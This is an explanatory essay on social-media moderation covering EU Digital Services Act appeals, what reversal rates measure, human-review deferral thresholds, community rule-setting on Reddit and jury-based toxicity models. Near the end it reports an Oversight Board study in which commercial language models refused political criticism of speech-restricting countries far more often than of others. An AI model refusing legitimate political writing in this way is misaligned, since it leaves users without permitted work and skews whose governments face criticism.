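Article 21 lets users take disputes with a platform to an independent body. One is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other services. Its decisions are not binding, as its staff explain in Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, so a user can win there and still not get an account back. According to the newspaper Dawn, the centre complained in October 2025 that platforms often refused to engage with it, and singled out YouTube.

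Hanson, whose business is in Portugal, should have been able to use this route even though Meta had ruled out another internal review. The January 2026 European Parliament question also covers whether the European Commission will set minimum standards for these disputes, including time limits and what platforms must do with the decisions.

The Commission can also press platforms directly. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a law firm's note on the Commission's preliminary findings, warns companies that inadequate appeals could lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue. Victims of abuse also need better access. On 3 December, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) covered Meta's duties to people who want to report posts on Facebook and Instagram.

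### What a reversal rate measures

According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed about 50 million (30%) of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems under the DSA. Outside dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions more often, in 52% of the cases concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025.

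The latest figures, from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), are higher still. The centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned about three quarters of the platforms' decisions where it could review the content. Some of these disputes concern posts that a platform left up. Glismann explains in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (2026) that users can complain to the centre when platforms delete too little as well as too much.

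None of these figures is the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong, because people don't appeal at random. Ben is more likely to appeal than a spammer who expects to lose. Let *e* be the share of all decisions that are wrong, and suppose that people are *k* times as likely to appeal against a wrong decision as against a correct one. If reviewers always recognise mistakes, the reversal rate is:

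*r* = *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

Solving for *e* gives the overall error rate:

*e* = *r* / (*r* + *k*(1 − *r*))

The table shows what a reversal rate of 30% would imply for different values of *k*.

| How much likelier people are to appeal a wrong decision | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 times as likely | 4.1% |
| 5 times as likely | 7.9% |
| Equally likely | 30.0% |
| Half as likely | 46.2% |

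Differences in who appeals may explain the last row. Spammers might appeal every ban, while the owner of a hacked account can't log in to complain. Without knowing who appeals, an outsider can't tell whether the overall error rate is above or below the reversal rate.

Atreja and colleagues' field experiment shows how much the choice to appeal can matter. For four months, they randomly assigned banned users who appealed to r/pics, a Reddit community with over 29 million members, to two groups. One group used the normal process, while the other had to answer questions about their past behaviour and the community's norms before a moderator would see the appeal. About 70% of the second group gave up, yet moderators granted roughly the same number of appeals in both groups.

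If the two groups were about the same size, the success rate among appeals that reached a moderator must have been roughly three times as high in the second group. Users were assigned to the groups at random, so the bans in the second group were no less accurate. The rate was higher because the extra questions removed many weak appeals, including 91.3% of those with toxic language. Some honest users may still have given up, even if the number of successful appeals was the same in both groups, because the additional information could have helped others win. The researchers were trying to reduce moderators' work, so their results don't show whether users trusted the process more.

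A granted appeal does not always mean the ban was a mistake. The Reddit moderators wanted to know whether users had thought about their behaviour and understood the rules. They could readmit someone who had deserved the ban but seemed unlikely to offend again.

Comparing reversal rates between companies requires similar caution. *DSA appeals do they work*, a personal analysis of platforms' complaint data, gives a rate of 9.6% for YouTube and 93.5% for the online shop SHEIN. The gap could reflect how many mistakes each company makes, but also who complains, what they complain about, and how willing reviewers are to overrule the first decision. A platform that rejected every appeal would have a reversal rate of zero, however many mistakes it made.

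The dispute bodies see an even more selective group of cases. Based on the 30% figure, platforms did not uphold about 115 million complaints. Appeals Centre Europe has received just over 65,000 disputes since November 2024, or roughly one for every 1,800 of those complaints. The periods differ and other bodies also take cases, but very few people take their complaints to a dispute body. Those who do may have unusually strong cases. To estimate the overall error rate, independent reviewers would have to check a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

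### Mistakes about facts and disagreements about norms

The angry users in these cases are easy to mistake for evidence that people reject automated judgments of ambiguous content. Most of their complaints concern something else. Rodney was not asking Meta to tolerate child exploitation material, and almost everybody agrees with the rule against it. The dispute was about who had controlled the accounts. An appeal has to do different things depending on what people disagree about:

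| What is in dispute | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Rodney's hacked accounts | Login records and proof of identity |
| Whether the software worked properly | The Discord fault | A search for every ban it caused |
| What a post means | Ben's joke | The conversation and the friends' history |
| What a rule covers | Whether a joke can "demean" | A published interpretation |
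| What a community now expects | The running group's new norm | A revised rule |

The first two rows describe decisions that would be mistakes under any reasonable norm. Neither a clearer definition of "demeaning" nor a classifier that kept up with changing slang would have helped Rodney. Hanson's case is harder to classify because rules against fraud can be vague about borderline cases, such as exaggerated advertising, and the published account doesn't describe what Meta considered deceptive.

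Some bans involve contested norms. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* draws on interviews with people who had lost Instagram or TikTok accounts, and finds particular barriers for transgender users and sex workers. They experienced the appeals as opaque and unjust. People disagree widely about sexual content, so these users may have objected to the rules as well as to how the platforms applied them. The interviews can't separate these objections. People who recovered their accounts easily also had less reason to take part.

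The Oversight Board's second account case, announced on 2 December 2026, also raises questions about what content means. According to *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026), Meta banned an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. The account had a racial slur in its name and had posted nothing apart from the picture. Meta decided that using the photograph in a profile signalled support for the organisation. The Board has asked for comments on how much context and discretion should matter in such cases. But a human reviewer made the decision, and the user did not appeal, so the case offers no evidence about trust in automated decisions.

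Signers of the petition against Meta's bans asked for explanations and human review of appeals, which would still allow software to make the first decision. They may have wanted human reviewers because they dislike machines, or because automated appeals had failed them. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* makes a similar complaint that ordinary users often get neither a clear explanation nor a meaningful chance to appeal to a human.

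A fault like Discord's would give a platform an unusual chance to test whether users care more about getting their accounts back or about having a person review their cases. Because the platform already knows it must restore thousands of accounts, it could randomly assign the affected users to a human or automated reviewer, tell them truthfully which one handled their case, and restore all the accounts equally quickly. If both groups trusted the platform equally a month later, getting the account back probably mattered more to them.

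## Sending doubtful cases to people

An appeal brings in a person after the software has acted. A platform can also involve a person earlier by having the software send them the cases it is unsure about, which researchers call deferral. A person who looked at Ben's comment before the platform removed it might have noticed Ana's laughing reply, and Ben would not have needed to complain.

### Two thresholds

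The usual method uses two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up posts that score below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a reviewer. The best thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules. Say that a missed violation costs the platform 6, a wrongful removal costs 4 and a review costs 1. The units are arbitrary, and for now the reviewer is always right. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of 6*p*, and removing it has an expected cost of 4(1 − *p*). The platform should refer the post when a review costs less than the cheaper of these two:

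1 < min(6*p*, 4(1 − *p*))

Leaving the post up has an expected loss above 1 if *p* is above 1/6, or about 0.17, and removing it has an expected loss above 1 if *p* is below 0.75. Posts with *p* between 0.17 and 0.75 therefore go to a person. A review is most valuable at *p* = 0.4, where either automated decision would have an expected loss of 2.4.

Ben's comment scored 0.83. If the score is well calibrated, removing the comment has an expected cost of 4 × 0.17 = 0.68, which is less than the cost of a review, so the software removes it without human review. If the company put the cost of a wrongful removal at 8 instead of 4, the expected cost would be 1.36 and a person would review the comment. Whether Ben gets a human reviewer therefore depends on the cost the company assigns to wrongly removing a joke, which users can't see.

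### Reviewers who make mistakes or have no time

Real reviewers are sometimes wrong. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, gives a more general formula that counts the machine's errors when the machine decides and the person's errors when it defers. If a reviewer is wrong with probability *q*, whatever the post, the cost of referring it rises from 1 to:

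1 + *q*(6*p* + 4(1 − *p*))

Because reviewers are scarce, reviewing one post can also delay the review of another. Both problems narrow the range of posts worth referring to them.

| Reviewer | Cost of a review | Posts worth referring |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0.17 to 0.75 |
| Always right | 2 | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 1 | 0.24 to 0.62 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 1 | 0.32 to 0.50 |
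| Wrong 30% of the time | 1 | None |

In the last row, the reviewer is still much more accurate than a coin flip, but the improvement over the software isn't worth the price of the review.

The shortage of reviewers is severe on the largest platforms. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures from Facebook for the spring of 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. They trace deferring at a fixed cost to 1957 research on character recognition, and argue that a fixed cost is the wrong assumption for moderation. When the queue is long, a harmful post may do most of its damage before a reviewer reads it.

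They find two faults in fixed thresholds. First, an average can hide how much posts of the same type differ. If every comment of one type is mildly rude, a mistake about any of them matters little, even if they sit exactly on the boundary. Reviewers' time may be better spent on a type that is usually harmless but occasionally contains a serious threat. Second, the thresholds don't adjust when the number of posts or reviewers changes.

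Lykouris and Weng's alternative compares the harm a review could prevent with the number of similar posts already waiting. The software refers a post if:

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected loss per hour from the better of the two automated decisions, *ℓ* is how many more hours people will see the post, *Q* is the number of similar posts in the queue, and *β* is a weight that the platform sets. If *r* is 0.4, *ℓ* is 100 and *β* is 0.1, the left side is 4. The software then refers the post to a person if four or fewer similar posts are waiting, and otherwise lets its own decision stand.

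Lykouris and Weng simulated a platform whose staff repeatedly fell from nine reviewers to two and then recovered. Their method did almost as well as an idealised benchmark with the same staff and no waiting. The alternatives lost far more, including one that adjusted to the expected numbers of posts and reviewers but not to the actual queue.

The method is efficient but may be hard to explain to users. The same comment from Ben, with the same score, could go to a human reviewer on a quiet Tuesday but not on a busy Sunday. Someone who expects a neutral procedure to treat like cases alike can reasonably object.

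Deferral also affects what the software can learn. Reviewers label only the posts that reach them, so the software gets no corrections on the rest. In a second simulation, one type of post was harmful 95% of the time, but another type always had the longer queue. A simpler version of the algorithm never sent the mostly harmful type to a reviewer, so it never learned to remove those posts. Lykouris and Weng solved this by giving one post at a time priority in the queue if its label would help the software learn.

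That reserved place could help a platform notice a change in norms, although the simulations don't test this. Lykouris and Weng assume that the harmfulness of each type of post stays the same and that reviewers are always right.

Meta may now be particularly short of reviewers. One employee told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company now moderates content with "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that employees described the AI systems as poor at nuance, especially outside English, and said it had become harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied by citing test results it had given in July, in which its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people.

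The employees and the company could both be right. A system can make fewer mistakes on average while difficult cases get worse treatment because fewer people are left to review them. Neither an average from Meta's tests nor the accounts of a few employees, who see the cases that went wrong, can show whether this is happening.

### Doubt that a reviewer cannot resolve

All these calculations depend on each post having a right answer that a reviewer can find. For many ambiguous posts, only the first half of the reviewer's job has such an answer.

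Two comments can both score 0.5 for different reasons. The first looks like an insult, but the software scored it without the rest of the thread. A reviewer opens the thread, finds a laughing reply and restores the comment, which satisfies everybody. With the second, the whole running group has seen the laughing reply and is evenly split over whether friends should insult each other there at all. Whichever side a reviewer chooses, half the group will disagree, just as it would have with the software's decision, so the platform has paid for a review without reducing the disagreement. On the ten AOL comments, professional moderators matched users' opinions less often than the software did.

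A review of the second comment can still be useful if it goes to someone with the authority to interpret the rule. That person can publish a decision on whether the rule covers friendly insults, which settles thousands of comments instead of the one a contractor's verdict would settle. Members it goes against will at least know the rule before they post again.

A platform could find out how much of the doubt comes from missing context by giving the same posts to two reviewers who can't see each other's answers. If they disagree on 300 of 1,000 posts when they see only the text, and on 100 when they also see the thread, context has settled 200 disagreements. More context of the same kind probably won't settle the other 100. For those, the platform needs to write a clearer rule or decide whose opinion counts.

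The software can also have high confidence in its rating of a comment that people disagree about. In the test of low-cost moderation models described earlier, the main model's confidence was barely related to human disagreement. If a model like that gives Ben's comment a score of 0.97, no reviewer sees the comment, even though four in ten annotators would keep it. Changing the thresholds would help only if the platform moved them so far that reviewers also received a large number of obvious violations.

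*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) estimates both how toxic a comment is and how much annotators would disagree about it. A platform could then refer posts that are likely to divide people, even when the model is confident. This would pick out the right posts more often, but the reviewer would still have to make one decision for everybody.

### Letting communities write their own rules

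A platform can let each community make its own decisions rather than making one for everybody, as Reddit does. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) explains that Reddit's employees enforce a content policy across the whole site, while volunteer moderators write and enforce further rules for their own communities. Members also vote posts up or down, which changes how many people see them.

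Setting a separate rule for each community can reduce the minimum number of users who disagree with the rule applied to them. If 60 of 100 users want friendly insults removed and 40 want them kept, at least 40 will disagree with any single rule. But if the users are split into two communities of 50, 45 users in one might want the insults removed, while 35 in the other want them kept. If each community follows its majority, only 5 + 15 = 20 users disagree with their rule. This works only because people with similar opinions are grouped together. If each community had 30 users who wanted the insults removed and 20 who wanted them kept, 40 users would still disagree.

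The moderators' main tool is AutoModerator, a program that Reddit built into the site in 2015, according to *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024). It looks for words or patterns the moderators have chosen, then removes the post or flags it for them, depending on their settings. The running group could set it to hold any comment containing "pathetic" until a moderator has read it, while a group for nervous beginners could have it delete the same comment at once.

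For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. They found that moderators relied heavily on the program. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes it as easy to update and interpret, and adaptable to each community's rules. A moderator can find the line that caught Ben's comment and change it the same evening, which nobody can do with a classifier.

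However, the program doesn't necessarily reduce the moderators' workload. They have to keep updating it as users' behaviour and language change, and they get a lot of messages from people it has wrongly banned. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) similarly reports that the program saves time but leaves people to fix the problems it causes. The bot's removal of a harmless comment for the word "europoor" is an example of the mistakes that moderators, who are volunteers on Reddit, have to correct.

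Word lists also can't express much of what moderators do. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky and interviewed 26 moderators and 13 members for two to four hours each. Every community had times or places where it relaxed its written rules. A Discord server about UFOs banned personal attacks but had a channel where members could call each other names for hours. Moderators still removed racist slurs and bullying there. Software that applied the written rules would also have removed the name-calling that the channel allowed.

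Moderators also looked beyond the text itself. In a Reddit community about gender and identity, a comment told a long personal story that included a phrase about being "a real woman", which could have been an affirmation or a jab at transgender women. A moderator checked the user's history, found activity in anti-trans communities, and removed both the comment and its author. A reviewer can reduce this kind of doubt because the user's history is evidence of what they meant. However, some users would consider it unfair to judge a comment partly by what its author had said elsewhere.

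Language models could let communities automate rules that word lists can't express. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, took part in the study and used it to develop a tool called Customizable Attributes. A moderator describes a rule in ordinary language, and the tool scores how well a comment complies with it. Nine moderators attended a workshop with Jigsaw's staff where participants tried an early version. Abonizio and colleagues report that participants became less sceptical once they could write and test their own rules.

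This is encouraging but limited evidence about trust. The study involved only a few moderators, who worked alongside the tool's developers and had control over the tool. Ordinary members of the running group would only receive its decisions, and the study didn't measure whether they trusted those decisions. In other experiments, telling people that a human and an AI had decided together had little overall effect on trust, but this tested a label, not a community's control over its own rules. Because of concerns about misuse, Jigsaw decided to give the tool to professional trust and safety teams instead of volunteers, so the people who helped design it were not the first to use it.

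Community rules don't specify whose norms should prevail. Abonizio and colleagues ask whether software should follow the published rules or the norms moderators enforce in practice. They saw two moderators reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on their standing in the group, and found that members and moderators didn't always agree about what the community was for.

A moderator of one Reddit community in the study said it grew from 15 million to 20 million people in about a month. Many newcomers hadn't read the rules, so on some posts the moderators allowed only people who had been active for a while to comment. This probably kept discussions on topic, but it also gave established members more influence over what the community would become. In the running group, the person who left after a week of mockery no longer has a say, so a poll of the remaining members would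 make the insults look more popular than they were.

Moderators also have their own interests. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that most of the Reddit communities they studied would have removed criticism of the moderators. A user who dislikes this can look for another group, but a small town or a rare disease may have only one.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

The jury method of Gordon and colleagues decides a case by predicting how chosen annotators would vote, so it needs a record of who gave each label. Most training datasets lack this record. The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 annotators had also stated their gender, race, political affiliation and other characteristics.

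The model predicts how each annotator would rate comments that none of them has seen, much as a streaming service predicts what a viewer will think of a film. A moderator then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men. The software picks annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 different juries of the same composition and takes the median of their averages. A comment that scores 1 or more counts as toxic.

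If the running group used this method, the composition of the jury could decide Ben's case. Suppose long-standing members would rate his comment 0.4 on average and newcomers would rate it 1.7. With seven long-standing members and five newcomers, the average is 0.94 and the comment stays up. Replacing one long-standing member with a newcomer raises the average to 1.05, and the comment is removed. The software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so a moderator could see how close the case was.

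The model's average error in predicting an individual's rating was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a conventional classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone. The error fell most for groups whose ratings the conventional classifier had predicted badly. For Black annotators, it dropped from 1.12 to 0.65. When the model had the annotators' group memberships but not their identities, the error was 0.81, so people in the same group clearly differed a great deal. An error of 0.61 is still large when a single point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic", although averaging over a jury cancels out some of it. For juries of ten, the error was 0.27.

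Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for a hypothetical platform, and could analyse 16 of them. The moderators gave non-White jurors a share of seats 2.9 times their share of the original annotators, often because the sample comments targeted those groups. These juries reversed a standard classifier's decision on about 14% of comments. Pairs of annotators had disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others, so the choice of jury mattered more for comments that divided people more.

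A reversal shows that different people would have decided differently, but not necessarily that the first decision was wrong. Somebody still has to argue that the chosen jurors are the right ones. Without a procedure for disclosing and challenging the jury's composition, the company that runs the platform picks the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a moderator who picks racist jurors, deliberately or not, will get a racist classifier. They suggest that platforms publish the composition of their juries and let affected people challenge it, as lawyers in American courts can object to the removal of a juror.

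They also warn that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. "The jury removed your comment" sounds more democratic than "our software removed your comment", but the jurors' votes are only predicted. The jurors haven't read or discussed the comment, and they can't ask Ana whether she minded. In earlier surveys, people rated panels of qualified members who deliberated as fairly legitimate, but we can't assume they would rate predicted votes as highly.

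Privacy is another concern, because a diverse jury may require data about matters as sensitive as sexual orientation, and somebody could leak or reconstruct that data. The jurors' opinions also date from when they labelled the comments. If the running group turns against insults next year, the platform will have to ask the group's members again, because a new mix of old opinions may not match the new norm.

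### The Oversight Board on language models

Deciding which cases people should see has become more urgent because platforms now want language models to make judgments they used to leave to reviewers. The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded to Meta's March 2026 plans within about a week. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), they welcomed several possible benefits. Language models might remove harmless speech less often, explain decisions better, find more violations, spare reviewers from seeing horrible material, and improve moderation in languages with little training data.

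The co-chairs also pointed out that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which make up much of ambiguous content. They worried about bias, invented facts and crises that develop faster than a company can adjust its systems. They asked Meta to audit the models' performance, publish its test results and accept independent oversight, which they consider necessary whether people or machines moderate.

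A study of ten commercial models from six providers, which the Board released in July, gives some reason to worry about bias. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026), the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries that protect it better. A model that refuses to write criticism of a government might still leave up a user's criticism, so a platform would have to test its moderation decisions separately.

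On 1 October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced new research that will lead to industry-wide guidance. The Board asked the public how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, and how platforms should route content, escalate cases to people, test the systems and handle appeals. CyberWell (2026), an advocacy group, replied that moderators need to interpret posts in context, and complained of inconsistent enforcement against accounts that have large audiences and repeatedly spread hateful content.

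The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It may therefore learn things that outside researchers can't, but those researchers will have trouble checking its conclusions unless Meta publishes the data.

Sarcasm is a good test of any answer to the Board's question about routing, because a model can misread it with high confidence. A platform that sends people only low-confidence cases will refer Ben's joke if the model is uncertain about it, but if the model confidently takes the joke literally, the platform will learn of the mistake only through an appeal. It should therefore also send people a random sample of high-confidence decisions. If the model makes ten million of these a day, checking one in 10,000 would take 1,000 reviews a day. Reviewers would need to see the whole thread, which in Ben's case includes Ana's reply.
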